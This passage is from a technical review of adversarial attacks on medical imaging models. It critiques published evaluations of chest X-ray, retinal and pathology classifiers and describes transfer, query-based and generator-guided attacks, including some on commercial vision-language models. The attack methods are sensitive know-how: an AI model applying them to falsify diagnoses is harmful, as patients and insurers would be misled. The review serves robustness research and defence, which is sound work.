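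Low figures like these need a baseline for comparison, so any robust accuracy should be reported with the share of images in the most common class. An attack cannot change the output of a program that calls every retina diseased, and on two evenly split classes that program's robust accuracy is 50%. On the two-class version of the retinal task, a smaller network trained with MART scored 55.0% on unaltered images and 49.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The network is robust, but it may have learned very little about retinas.

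Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, avoid the problem by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. By this measure, a model that always predicts the most common class scores no better than chance. They trained models with TRADES on five public collections of small medical images. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, these models kept between 57% and 74% balanced accuracy, while models without the defence kept essentially none. This is probably the best evidence so far that adversarial training works on medical images. But the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the effect of many small changes grows with the number of pixels. The 224-by-224 images that Ma and colleagues attacked have 49 times as many.

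In exchange, accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2 to 12 percentage points. The largest drop was on tissue slides, from 88.6% to 76.1%.

An experiment by Mouton and colleagues explains the loss. They altered each training image so that an ordinary model assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a radiologist, the new training set would look like unchanged images with wrong labels. Yet a new model trained on it scored 81.6% at detecting pneumonia on unaltered, correctly labelled chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. It could only have learned from faint patterns that people cannot see and attackers can easily flip. Those patterns help with diagnosis, but adversarial training teaches a model to ignore them.

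Ignoring them can also help when nobody is attacking. On retinal scans degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar faults, the ordinary model had a balanced accuracy of 27.7%, and the adversarially trained one had 60.9%. Adversarial training improved results on four of the five collections, all but the pneumonia X-rays. The faults were artificial, so it is still unclear whether the benefit carries over to images from another hospital.

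Dong and colleagues found adversarial training more effective for outlining structures than for diagnosis. Lung outlines on chest X-rays were graded by an overlap score, where 1 is a perfect outline. PGD at 8/255 reduced an ordinary model's score from 0.988 to as low as 0.246, but reduced the adversarially trained model's score only from 0.981 to 0.860. They did not run AutoAttack on this task, so the adversarially trained model's score could drop further.

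Their results for diagnosing 14 chest diseases were much weaker. Adversarial training did not lower the AUC on unaltered X-rays, which was 71.4%, compared with 71.0% for the ordinary model. A milder version, trained at 4/255, raised it to 73.6%. But under a PGD attack at 4/255, a budget of four grey levels, the more robust of the two adversarially trained models had an AUC of 53.1%. This was the best defence in the benchmark, yet it ranked sick and healthy patients hardly better than chance. At 8/255, its AUC fell to 35.5%.

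## Chest X-ray classifiers re-examined across datasets and metrics

Most of the chest X-ray models described so far answer a single question, such as whether a lung has collapsed. But a radiologist may note several findings on one film, and a colleague may disagree about one of them. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, argued that these complications make robustness much harder to measure than earlier studies had assumed. They audited those studies and then ran a broader experiment. The audit is convincing, but the experiment is less so because the attack was probably too weak, judging by several of the published figures.

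### What the earlier studies tested

Ghamizi and colleagues started from two surveys and collected 16 peer-reviewed papers, published from 2018 to 2021, on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. The list includes papers by Finlayson and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues.

Each of the 16 papers drew its conclusions from a single chest X-ray dataset. Five used images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), five used images of COVID-19 and four used images of pneumonia. Nine papers tested only one network architecture, and nine tested only models that give a yes-or-no answer. Five considered an attacker with less than full access to the model. Seven tested some defence, but Ghamizi and colleagues judged only two of those defences strong. Fourteen papers used attacks that can be strong, such as PGD, but ran them for very few steps and with small budgets.

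The short attacks are the most serious problem, since a weak attack makes any model look more robust than it is. The range of data and architectures is also narrow, so a hospital that uses different scanners and a different architecture cannot tell whether the result would apply to its model.

The audit's argument that yes-or-no tests make models look too robust is less certain. Ghamizi and colleagues believe this because a model that checks for many diseases at once is easier to attack, but *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) takes the opposite view. The disagreement may stem from the attacker's goal. With 18 answers, an attacker has 18 chances to change any one of them, but must get all 18 right to produce a particular set. The 2020 comparison used targeted attacks, which aim for chosen labels.

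### Scoring a film with several diseases

The definition of an adversarial example assumes that the image has a correct answer, which the attack leaves unchanged. Ghamizi and colleagues cite an old estimate that radiologists misread 32% of abnormal chest films, or 3% to 4% of all films in daily practice. Labeling the public datasets introduced further errors. Software assigned the labels in the NIH collection (112,000 images) and in CheXpert (224,000 images), and CheXpert also has an "uncertain" label. In PadChest (160,000 images), doctors annotated only 27% of the reports by hand. If an attack changes a model's answer on a disputed film, doctors may disagree about whether the new answer is wrong.

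To allow for this, Ghamizi and colleagues proposed k-robust accuracy. The tester lists the k labels that the model considers most probable after the attack, lists the top k true labels, and counts the overlap:

k-accuracy = (number of labels on both lists) / k

Suppose a film shows fluid around the lung, a partly collapsed lung and an enlarged heart. After the attack, the model ranks the partly collapsed lung first, the fluid second and a hernia third. Two of its top three labels are right, so the film scores 67% at k = 3. The model's score is the average over all films.

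At k = 1 the score should be ordinary accuracy, but here it depends on which of three equally true labels is ranked first, and the definition has no rule for breaking such ties. A film with one disease has a similar problem at k = 3, because two of the three "true" labels must come from the 17 diseases the patient does not have. Later in the paper, Ghamizi and colleagues describe the score as a comparison with the model's original prediction. That version has no ties, but it measures whether the attack changed the prediction rather than whether the prediction was correct.

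The score also needs a baseline. Ranking 18 labels at random would average 5.6% (1/18) at k = 1 and 16.7% (3/18) at k = 3.

### How the ranking changes

Ghamizi and colleagues compared six DenseNet-121 models trained on different data. One was trained on a combination of the NIH, CheXpert and PadChest collections, and each of the others on a single collection. They attacked films drawn at random from a test set of each collection, using PGD with 25 steps and a budget of one grey level. The table shows the results on NIH films for attacks prepared on the target model itself.

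| Model's training data | k = 1 | Rank | k = 3 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78% | 1 | 21.41% | 4 |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 2 | 34.94% | 1 |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 3 | 27.94% | 3 |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 4 | 21.16% | 5 |
| Combined | 4.78% | 5 | 32.12% | 2 |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 6 | 6.28% | 6 |

The NIH model is the best choice by the first column, and the PadChest model is the best by the third. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that mixing datasets makes models less robust, although this is common practice. Their conclusion fits the combined model's fifth place at k = 1, but not its second place at k = 3. When they include the transfer attacks in the average, the combined model ranks first at k = 3, with 35.6%.

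They also take the higher scores at k = 3 as a sign that the models remain fairly robust, since the correct labels still rank near the top. Some of that increase comes from the larger k alone, because the score from random ordering also triples. The CheXpert model does worse than random ordering in both columns.

Results depended on the test films as much as on the metric. At k = 1, the NIH model scored 13.78% on NIH films, 34.38% on CheXpert films and 3.31% on PadChest films. Of two networks trained on the combined data, DenseNet-121 scored higher on NIH films (4.78% against 3.31%), but ResNet-50 scored higher on PadChest films (11.44% against 8.62%).

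These results seem to confirm the audit's complaint about single-dataset studies, but Ghamizi and colleagues do not report k-accuracy on unaltered films. They report only that every model has an average AUC above 0.79. This is not a substitute, because AUC compares patients with each other, one disease at a time, while k-accuracy compares diseases within one patient. For example, a model could give a hernia score of 0.6 to every patient with a hernia and 0.5 to everyone else. Its AUC for hernia would be perfect, but if its scores for other diseases rarely reached 0.5, it would rank hernia first for almost everyone.

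The table does not show whether the NIH model fell to 13.78% from 80% or from 16%. The tenfold difference between CheXpert and PadChest films might reflect ordinary accuracy more than the effect of attacks.

### Signs of a weak attack

An attacker who searches well never does worse with a bigger budget, because every alteration allowed under a limit of half a grey level is also allowed under a limit of four grey levels. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise testers to check that attack success rises with the budget, that many-step attacks beat one-step attacks, and that white-box attacks beat transfer attacks. When a check fails, the tester knows that the attack missed some harmful alterations.

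The chest X-ray experiment fails two of these checks. When Ghamizi and colleagues raised the budget from 0.5 to 4 grey levels, accuracy at k = 1 rose from 3.84% to 8.06%, although true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. They called the increase unexpected and suggested that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

On the combined model, transfer attacks also did more damage than the white-box attack, which should be at least as strong. At k = 1, the attack prepared on the combined model itself reduced its accuracy to 4.78%, while attacks prepared on the other five models reduced it to between 2.25% and 2.53%. An attacker with full knowledge could have used the transferred images, so the combined model's robust accuracy at this budget is at most 2.25%, less than half of what the white-box test measured. Three of the other models show the same reversal by much smaller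 margins, some of which could be chance.

Transfer attacks prepared on five different models left the NIH model with almost identical scores, from 15.66% to 15.81%. Effective attacks would probably produce more varied scores, so it is likely that these attacks did almost nothing and that the scores are close to the missing figures for unaltered films. If so, the direct attack lowered the NIH model's accuracy only from about 15.7% to 13.78% and roughly doubled the combined model's accuracy.

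The budget experiment fits this explanation if it used the combined model, which seems likely from the numbers. Accuracy at k = 1 would then rise from about 2.4% without an attack to 3.84% at half a grey level, 4.78% at one and 8.06% at four, while accuracy at k = 3 would fall from about 36% to 34.56%, 32.12% and 13%. The attack would thus be removing correct labels from the top three while moving a correct label into first place more often.

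More steps would not necessarily fix that. PGD raises whatever loss the tester gives it, and raising the total error across all 18 labels does not necessarily change which label comes first. Ghamizi and colleagues found that going from 5 steps to 50 made little difference at a budget of half a grey level.

Counting film by film across all the attacks and the unaltered film would have prevented such results. Ghamizi and colleagues mention AutoAttack as current good practice but used PGD. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* attributes AutoAttack's popularity partly to its automatic convergence checks, which would help set the number of steps. However, AutoAttack assumes one correct class per image, so a tester would need to adapt its losses for films with several diseases.

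### Aiming for diseases that rarely occur together

Ghamizi and colleagues designed another attack to find errors that would do more clinical harm, using rare combinations of diseases as a proxy for harm. This attack also turned out to be much stronger.

The attack starts from counts of how often each pair of diseases appears together on the NIH films, inverted so that rare pairs get high weights. For each film, the attacker takes the model's most probable label and looks up the weights of the other diseases paired with it. A targeted version of PGD then pushes the model's 18 outputs towards those weights. For example, infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) often appears with atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) but rarely with pneumothorax (air outside the lung that makes it collapse). If the most probable label is infiltration, the attack therefore pushes harder towards pneumothorax than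 towards atelectasis.

With one of the three loss functions tested, this attack cut the NIH model's accuracy at k = 1 from 13.78% to 2.69%. At k = 3, it cut the combined model's accuracy from 32.12% to 11.12%. The RSNA model's accuracy fell to 0% at both values of k.

Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that their risk-based threat model produces more successful attacks. But an untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer, including those the targeted attack produces, so with the same budget the best untargeted attack must do at least as well as the targeted one. The fall from 13.78% to 2.69% is strong evidence that the original attack was far from the worst case. It also undermines the paper's broader conclusions that some chest X-ray models are resilient and that earlier reports of 100% success for PGD are far from true.

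The choice of metric mattered even more under the new attack. The RSNA model was the most robust of the six by mean squared error, with its outputs differing from the original prediction by only 0.01 to 0.02 on that measure. But it was the worst by k-accuracy, with no correct label among its top three on any film.

### Is a rare combination a harmful one?

The idea makes some sense. If two diseases often occur together, a doctor who is given the wrong one may still check for the other. Confusing two diseases that have the same treatment also does little harm.

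The risk score is an incomplete measure of harm because it leaves out missed disease. The tester calculates it by multiplying each of the model's outputs by its weight and adding the results. A model that gives every disease a probability near zero therefore gets a risk score near zero, even if the patient has a collapsed lung that needs urgent treatment. Ghamizi and colleagues themselves list missed diseases as one of the two main risks in diagnosis.

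Some conditions that often occur together are also dangerous to confuse. Emphysema makes a collapsed lung more likely, but the chest drain used to treat a collapse can injure a patient who has only emphysema. A radiologist is more likely to question a strange combination of conditions than a plausible wrong diagnosis, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed would choose the plausible one.

How rarely diseases appear together also depends on how common each one is. Hernias seldom appear on these films, so they seldom appear with anything else. Unless the normalisation corrects for this, the attack will tend to push predictions towards rare diseases regardless of their consequences.

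It is also unclear how much the attack raised the risk score, because the attacked models scored between 0.17 and 0.28 but there are no scores for unaltered films or for the ordinary attack. An ordinary attack may already produce odd combinations of diseases. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) compared the label correlations of CheXNet, a chest X-ray model, before and after a PGD attack. The attack brought the probabilities of different diseases closer together, which makes unusual pairs more likely.

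A better measure would weight each possible mistake by its consequences. Clinicians could set the weights, with a high one for a missed collapsed lung and a low one for confusing two infections that need the same antibiotic. Ghamizi and colleagues propose something close to this, judging diseases by similarity of treatment, but they did not test it.

*CoRPA* (2025) changes clinical concepts to generate false radiology reports and matching X-rays that resemble realistic misdiagnoses. Models that resisted conventional attacks did much worse on these images. These attacks are closer to the errors that doctors worry about, but because each X-ray is newly generated, someone has to confirm that the correct diagnosis has not changed.

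### Evaluations published in 2026

Recent studies still have many of the faults that the audit found. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, evaluated a chest X-ray model with Nigerian clinics in mind. They used 600 of the dataset's 85,318 images to fine-tune the model and 150 to test it. Their only attack was a single-step, FGSM-type method, which Carlini and colleagues advise against using alone.

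In Gabriel and Yusuf's white-box test, the attack lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0% with a budget of 0.021, about five grey levels. PGD with almost the same budget had reduced the accuracy of Finlayson and colleagues' chest model to 0%. The models and tasks differ, but 62.0% is very unlikely to be close to the worst case. The test almost certainly understates the risk from an attacker with access to the model, although Gabriel and Yusuf warn that it may overstate the real-world risk.

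The paper describes the decline in accuracy as monotonic, but accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.0% when the attack budget doubled. The difference is three films out of 150, so it could be chance. The 95% confidence interval around 62.0% runs from 54.2% to 69.8%, so a sample of this size can detect only a large effect.

Gabriel and Yusuf also argue that scanner differences and JPEG compression cause changes similar in size to adversarial perturbations, so clinical systems may already be at risk. This argument ignores the direction of the change, which made a 224-fold difference in the linear example at the start. To support the claim, they would have needed to test the model on real images from different scanners and on compressed files.

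Lee, Wong and Ebadi (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Chest X-Ray Classification*, used more data and more attacks. They tested six models that sort films into healthy, tuberculosis and COVID-19, and they reported accuracy on unaltered films. One of their results still fails a basic check, that multi-step attacks should do at least as much damage as single-step ones. On their more balanced dataset, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 0.5% under single-step FGSM, but only to 21.0% under PGD, 23.4% under another iterative attack and 53.5% under BIM. These figures contradict their statement that the multi-step attacks consistently did more damage. Given the FGSM result, the model's robust accuracy is at most 0.5%.

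Lee and colleagues prefer a filter that rejects films by their Mahalanobis distance, the same measure that failed against Yao and colleagues' attack. With the filter, ResNet-50 scored 96.9% under all four attacks. As Lee and colleagues explain, the scores are the same because they count only the films that pass the filter. A filter that rejected every altered film would get the same score even if it also rejected half of the genuine films. The tables do not show how many films Lee and colleagues' filter rejected. They also acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attackers.

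A much larger study, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* by Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), has a more basic problem. They ran 3,500 combinations of models, attacks, budgets and datasets, including CheXpert. Attack success barely changed as the budget grew 16-fold. For convolutional networks under white-box attack, it stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%. They conclude that attack success is largely independent of the size of the alteration.

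A simpler explanation is that the models could not classify the images even before the attack. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on everyday photographs and did not fine-tune them for any of the medical tasks. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer was wrong afterwards, and they did not report accuracy on unaltered images. If a model is wrong about nearly every image, the measured success rate will be high and will barely change with the attack.

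Some studies follow better practice. *The Robustness of Deep Learning Models to Adversarial Attacks* reports AutoAttack results for models trained on ChestX-ray8, an earlier version of the NIH collection. Mouton and colleagues also used AutoAttack and published scores from before and after the attack, so readers can see how much it reduced performance. On pneumonia X-rays, their adversarially trained model's balanced accuracy fell from 83.68% to 73.85%.

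Even so, their chest X-ray test used one dataset, one architecture and one yes-or-no question, on very small images. Ghamizi and colleagues covered three large collections and 18 labels, but their attack sometimes improved the model's score. None of these studies combines that range of data with an attack strong enough to test the models' robustness.

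## Attacks on eye, chest and pathology models without access to the model

The strongest attacks described so far use the model's gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. Critics of these tests object that hardly any real attacker will have one.

### The attacker no hospital will meet

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers mostly get past machine-learning systems with simple tricks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise states that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade software that detects network intruders.

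Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that someone who can break into a hospital's systems and alter a scan unnoticed could change the patient's record instead, with much less effort. They rate white-box attacks of this kind as impractical. They also cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers.

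This argument is good for intruders who break into a system but weaker for fraud. In the insurance scenario of Finlayson and colleagues, the doctor already writes the record, and the insurer checks it with an algorithm because the insurer does not trust it. The doctor also supplies the image, so the doctor does not need to break into anything. The doctor lacks only a copy of the insurer's model.

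An attacker without access to a model may need only a similar one. Most developers start from public networks, which are usually pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Raff and colleagues concede that this makes some details of a model easy to guess. An attacker can build a substitute from the same public parts and use it to prepare a transfer attack.

### How much the attacker has to guess

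*Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2021) measured how similar the attacker's substitute model has to be to the target model for an attack to work. The attacker could not see the target model or send it any test images.

They used 88,702 retinal photographs to detect diabetic eye disease that needs a referral, 112,120 chest X-rays to detect 14 findings, and 327,680 small patches from lymph node slides to detect spread of breast cancer. For each task, they trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 models, starting some from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. They also split the training data into halves with no patients in common, so that they could train the attacker's model and the target model on different patients.

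The attacks were FGSM and PGD, with a budget of about 2.5 grey levels. Bortsova and colleagues chose this budget because it was the largest at which the changes still looked subtle to them in all three fields. As a control, they shuffled each attack's pixel changes to random positions in the image, which kept the size of every change but destroyed the pattern. The shuffled changes lowered the AUC by at most one percentage point.

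The table shows the AUC when both models learned from the same images, averaged over the two attacks and the two architectures.

| Target model | Attacker's model | Retina | Chest | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | No attack | 94% | 78% | 87% |
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained, same architecture | 0% | 31% | 61% |
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained, different architecture | 24% | 50% | 75% |
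| Pre-trained | Random start, same architecture | 80% | 55% | 71% |
| Pre-trained | Random start, different architecture | 86% | 59% | 75% |
| Random start | No attack | 86% | 75% | 87% |
| Random start | Random start, same architecture | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| Random start | Random start, different architecture | 55% | 64% | 71% |

The AUC of 0% for retinal photographs means that the model ranked practically every diseased eye below every healthy one. Even a white-box attack could not have lowered the AUC further, and this attacker worked without access to the model. An attack using a pre-trained substitute with a different architecture from the target model still reduced the AUC to 24%.

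Pre-training had the opposite effect in pathology, where pairs of pre-trained models were harder to attack than randomly initialized pairs. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that the effect tracked how much pre-training improved performance on unaltered images. The gain was 8 points of AUC for retinal images, 3 for chest X-rays and none for pathology. They suggest that a model that gains more from ImageNet pre-training also retains more of what it learned there, which makes it more similar to other models pre-trained the same way. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets.

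### Does private data help?

Keeping a hospital's patient images from an attacker partly protected randomly initialized models. When the attacker used the same architecture but trained on other patients' images, the AUC under attack rose from 44% to 56% for retinas, from 48% to 56% for chest X-rays and from 41% to 67% for pathology. Halving the attacker's training set raised the retinal AUC further, to 75%.

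But most developers do use pre-training, and the one experiment that combined it with different data for the attacker is less encouraging. Bortsova and colleagues trained target models on small sets, about 3,900 images for the retinal model, and gave the attacker ten times as many images from other patients. The pre-trained retinal model fell from 88% to 13% when the attacker used the same architecture, and to 45% when the attacker used the other architecture. The chest model fell only from 69% to 58%, and the pathology model from 79% to 73%.

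Attacks barely reduced the performance of small, randomly initialized models. The retinal model's AUC fell only from 61% to 60%, but it was already close to the 50% expected by chance.

These experiments may overstate the danger because the target and attacker always used data from the same public collection, whereas a real hospital's cameras and patients would differ more. They also understate it because the attacker used only one substitute model and the published figures average two attacks. In an earlier test on randomly initialised retinal models, FGSM cut the AUC to 44% and PGD only to 56%, so a real attacker would have picked FGSM. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM in a direct attack, but in a transfer attack its extra steps may fit the alteration too closely to the substitute.

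Bortsova and colleagues also question the claim by Ma and colleagues that medical models are unusually easy to attack. They found that when attackers had no access to the model, the changes to the images became visible before the attack became very effective. However, they tested this only on randomly initialized models. The performance of the pre-trained retinal models had already fallen to 0% with changes that looked subtle.

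### Models that answer questions about a scan

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. The most capable are commercial, and their developers keep the weights secret. A transfer attack on one of these is a stricter test of whether secrecy protects a model, because the attacker does not know the architecture, the training data or the starting weights.

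Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, ran such a test with 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound and skin images. They used four public image-recognition networks to prepare alterations, limited to 16 grey levels and to parts of the image away from the suspected disease. They then tested the altered images on six models: two general ones with public weights (InternVL and QwenVL), two medical ones (BioMedLlama-Vision and MedVLM-R1) and two closed commercial ones (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

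Their main measure is an average score, not the share of attacks that succeeded. A language model compared the answers before and after each attack and gave a score from 0 to 1. Under the scoring instructions, a clear change of diagnosis gets 0.7 or more, an ambiguous one gets 0.4 to 0.6, and a change of no medical importance gets 0.2 to 0.3, so a completely harmless attack could score 0.25. Answers that switch to another kind of scan or bring in unrelated findings score near zero, although they would also be serious failures in a clinic.

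On this scale the attack scored 0.79 on InternVL, 0.75 on QwenVL and 0.68 on BioMedLlama-Vision. It scored between 0.45 and 0.51 on GPT-5, depending on the type of image, and between 0.43 and 0.52 on Gemini. The paper marks the GPT-5 ultrasound result as "predicted". An average of 0.47 could mean that nearly every answer changed a little, or that some diagnoses flipped while most stayed the same. The score compares the two answers with each other and not with the correct diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether either answer was wrong.

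This is fair evidence that alterations prepared on public networks can affect closed models, but it does not show how often they cause a wrong diagnosis. The improvement over older attacks is also smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text reports a combined score for effect and image quality of 0.408 for GPT-5, nearly double the 0.225 it gives for the best rival, but the paper's table lists a rival at 0.330.

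The attack was much weaker when the alterations were smaller. Cutting the budget from 16 grey levels to 4 lowered the score from 0.48 to 0.33 on Gemini and from 0.39 to 0.25 on MedVLM-R1, which is about what a harmless attack would get. At 16 grey levels the changes were probably visible, although the paper describes them as imperceptible. Three medical interns rated image quality at 3.5 out of 5 on average, where 3 means noticeable changes and 5 means an image indistinguishable from the original.

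Ghosh and colleagues also tried defences that process the image before it reaches the model, including added random noise and ComDefend, which compresses and rebuilds the image. The defences seem to have helped quite a bit, although Ghosh and colleagues stress that their attack still beat an older one. The score was about 0.51 on QwenVL, compared with 0.75 in the main test, and about 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision, compared with 0.68. But nobody adapted the attack to these defences, and adaptive attackers have beaten similar filters on ordinary classifiers.

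Newer models have since replaced both commercial models, and these can also be fooled. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and a Claude model all describe an altered picture of a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples with everyday pictures, so they don't show how often the models would fail on medical images.

An attacker who can send the model many test images can also adjust the image according to the answers. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* reports such attacks on two sizes of the medical model MedGemma and on a general model. The attacker saw the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words, but not its weights. More than 40% of the attacks on multiple-choice questions succeeded. This figure is easier to interpret than the scores above because it counts only questions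 that the model had answered correctly before the attack. A hospital could block this attack by hiding the probabilities and limiting the number of queries, but that would not protect against a transfer attack.

### Worst case and expected harm

Secrecy therefore helps, but how much depends on how well the attacker guesses. This does not address the critics' main point that a hospital should care about the attacks it is likely to face.

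The two sides are partly talking about different quantities, worst-case risk and expected harm. Only expected harm depends on whether the attacker in the threat model exists. Raff and colleagues define the risk from an attack as its probability multiplied by its cost, then add the cost of ordinary errors.

A model can do better on one quantity and worse on the other. Suppose a clinic reads 10,000 retinal photographs a year and can choose between two models. The numbers are invented.

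| | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy under the strongest attack | 0% | 60% |
| Errors a year if 10 images are altered | about 510 | about 1,003 |
| Errors a year if 1,000 images are altered | 1,450 | 1,300 |

If attackers alter 10 of 10,000 images, the ordinary model gets all 10 wrong, along with 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500. The adversarially trained model gets only 4 of the altered images wrong but makes 999 other errors. It is far better in the worst case but makes about twice as many mistakes overall. The two models make the same number of mistakes when attackers alter about 7.7% of all images.

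This assumes that all errors are equally harmful. Raff and colleagues point out that an error under attack can do far more harm, as when a fraudster moves the money abroad. In the example with 10 altered images, the adversarially trained model prevents 6 errors under attack but adds about 500 ordinary ones, so it is worth using if an error under attack does more than about 83 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

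Their calculation favours the robust model because they assume it resists every attack. If all errors count equally, the robust model does better overall when the accuracy it loses on unaltered images is less than the share of attacked images times the ordinary model's accuracy. If attackers alter 1% of inputs and the ordinary model is 95% accurate, the robust one must reach at least 94.05%. Few medical models come close to that. The tissue-slide model of Mouton and colleagues lost 12.5 points of balanced accuracy, from 88.6%. If we treat that as ordinary accuracy, attackers would have to alter about 14% of the slides before the robust model did better.

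Nobody knows what share of images are attacked. Raff and colleagues put it near zero for white-box attacks, low for black-box ones and medium for grey-box ones, but these are their own judgements. The lack of known cases is some evidence that attacks are rare, though a successful one would look like an ordinary mistake by the model. They suggest having experts check a random sample of the model's answers, which would use data to set a loose upper limit on the share of successful attacks. If experts find errors in 5% of the sample, successful attacks cannot account for much more than 5% of all answers.

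The share of inputs that are attacks is also not fixed, because fraud increases when it is easy and pays well. A hospital that picks the ordinary model because attacks are rare today is assuming that they will stay rare after insurers start to rely on the model. A worst-case test shows how much the hospital could lose if that assumption is wrong.

### Why a black-box result is not a worst case

White-box and black-box tests are both useful for decisions if reports correctly state what each one measures. A strong white-box test, adapted to any defence, gives the best available estimate of the worst case, but it cannot show how many patients will come to harm. A black-box test with a realistic substitute model can help estimate expected harm, but only together with some idea of who will attack, how often and with what substitute. Bortsova and colleagues make a similar distinction when they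 describe their figures as realistic estimates rather than an upper bound on robustness.

A failed black-box attack proves very little about the worst case, because an attack built on a better substitute model may succeed. When Ghosh and colleagues left out one of their four public networks, the score on Gemini dropped from about 0.46 to 0.04. A tester who used only the other three might have concluded that the attack does not work on Gemini.

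Results for the pre-trained retinal models support the same point with a cleaner measure. Their AUC was 86% when the attack used a randomly initialized substitute with a different architecture, but 0% when it used the same budget and a substitute built from the usual public components. A manufacturer could truthfully publish the 86% as the result of a black-box test.

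## Altered chest X-rays checked by clinicians

Almost every attack described so far limits how much each pixel can change and counts any answer that differs from the original diagnosis as the model's error. This only makes sense if changes within the limit leave the correct diagnosis the same. If an alteration removes the visible signs of a disease from the X-ray, a model that stops reporting the disease is right.

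### What a pixel budget misses

In a hypothetical example, the edge of a collapsed lung appears as a thin line eight grey levels brighter than its surroundings. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to four grey levels can erase the line by darkening it by four and brightening its surroundings by four. Dong and colleagues allowed changes of up to eight grey levels in their tests of adversarial training.

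A budget also excludes harmless changes. If a patient stands slightly to one side, the diagnosis stays the same, but pixels along the edge of every rib may change by dozens of grey levels. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes both points about images in general and uses a slight rotation as its example of a large but harmless change. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) likewise argues that a small pixel distance may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

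A behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that none of the usual pixel distances matched human perception, and neither did two more elaborate measures, structural similarity and distances between a deep network's features. It also surveyed 32 publications, 27 of which used pixel distances. Of those, a fifth assumed a good match with perception without giving evidence, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no reason.

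Two chest X-rays can look nearly the same but differ in the one line a radiologist needs for a diagnosis, so even a perfect measure of visual similarity could not establish that an alteration left the diagnosis unchanged. One advantage of a limit on pixel changes is that anyone can check whether an image is within it.

### Searching with an image generator

In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) searched for failures without a pixel budget. They used Stable Diffusion, a public generator that turns random noise into pictures guided by a written prompt. They reasoned that because a generator has learned what images look like, its output should look more natural than an X-ray with computed noise added.

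The search repeats four steps for each film:

1. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a smaller set of numbers, z₀.
2. The attacker mixes in random noise ε to get z = √α · z₀ + √(1 − α) · ε. The closer α is to 1, the less noise there is.
3. The generator estimates the noise and removes it, guided by the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", in which t is a placeholder with no fixed meaning. A decoder turns the result back into an X-ray.
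4. The classifier reads this X-ray. The attacker computes the gradient of its error and adjusts how the prompt is converted into numbers, so that the next version misleads the classifier more.

The classifier and the image-making part of the generator never change. The attacker keeps the version with the smallest average squared pixel difference from the original among those that fool the classifier. The attack is white-box because it requires passing the gradient through the classifier.

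In *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*, Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues (2025) had already attacked breast ultrasound classifiers in much the same way. They ran 500 rounds per image and used only low noise levels, which mainly affect edges and fine texture.

Pal and colleagues require the altered film to be approximately equal to the original and choose the closest successful image, but they give no number for how close it must be. The perturbation set therefore has no boundary, so nobody can define robust accuracy or issue a certificate.

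The generator's output also probably doesn't represent plausible variation in X-rays. Pal and colleagues do not describe training the generator on X-rays, and Medghalchi and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion's vocabulary lacks even the word "benign".

### How far performance fell

Pal and colleagues attacked three network architectures on two tasks: detecting atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and assigning up to 15 labels to each film. The table gives the AUC on a scale from 0 to 1.

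| Attack | One disease, DenseNet | One disease, ResNet | One disease, EfficientNet | Many, DenseNet | Many, ResNet | Many, EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7931 | 0.7561 | 0.6777 | 0.8319 | 0.7810 | 0.7989 |
| FGSM | 0.4986 | 0.7327 | 0.6494 | 0.5230 | 0.5164 | 0.5232 |
| PGD | 0.4531 | 0.7451 | 0.6625 | 0.5641 | 0.5027 | 0.4959 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.4496 | 0.6894 | 0.5337 | 0.5373 | 0.5380 | 0.5080 |
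| Generator | 0.3885 | 0.5646 | 0.4032 | 0.4878 | 0.4531 | 0.4441 |

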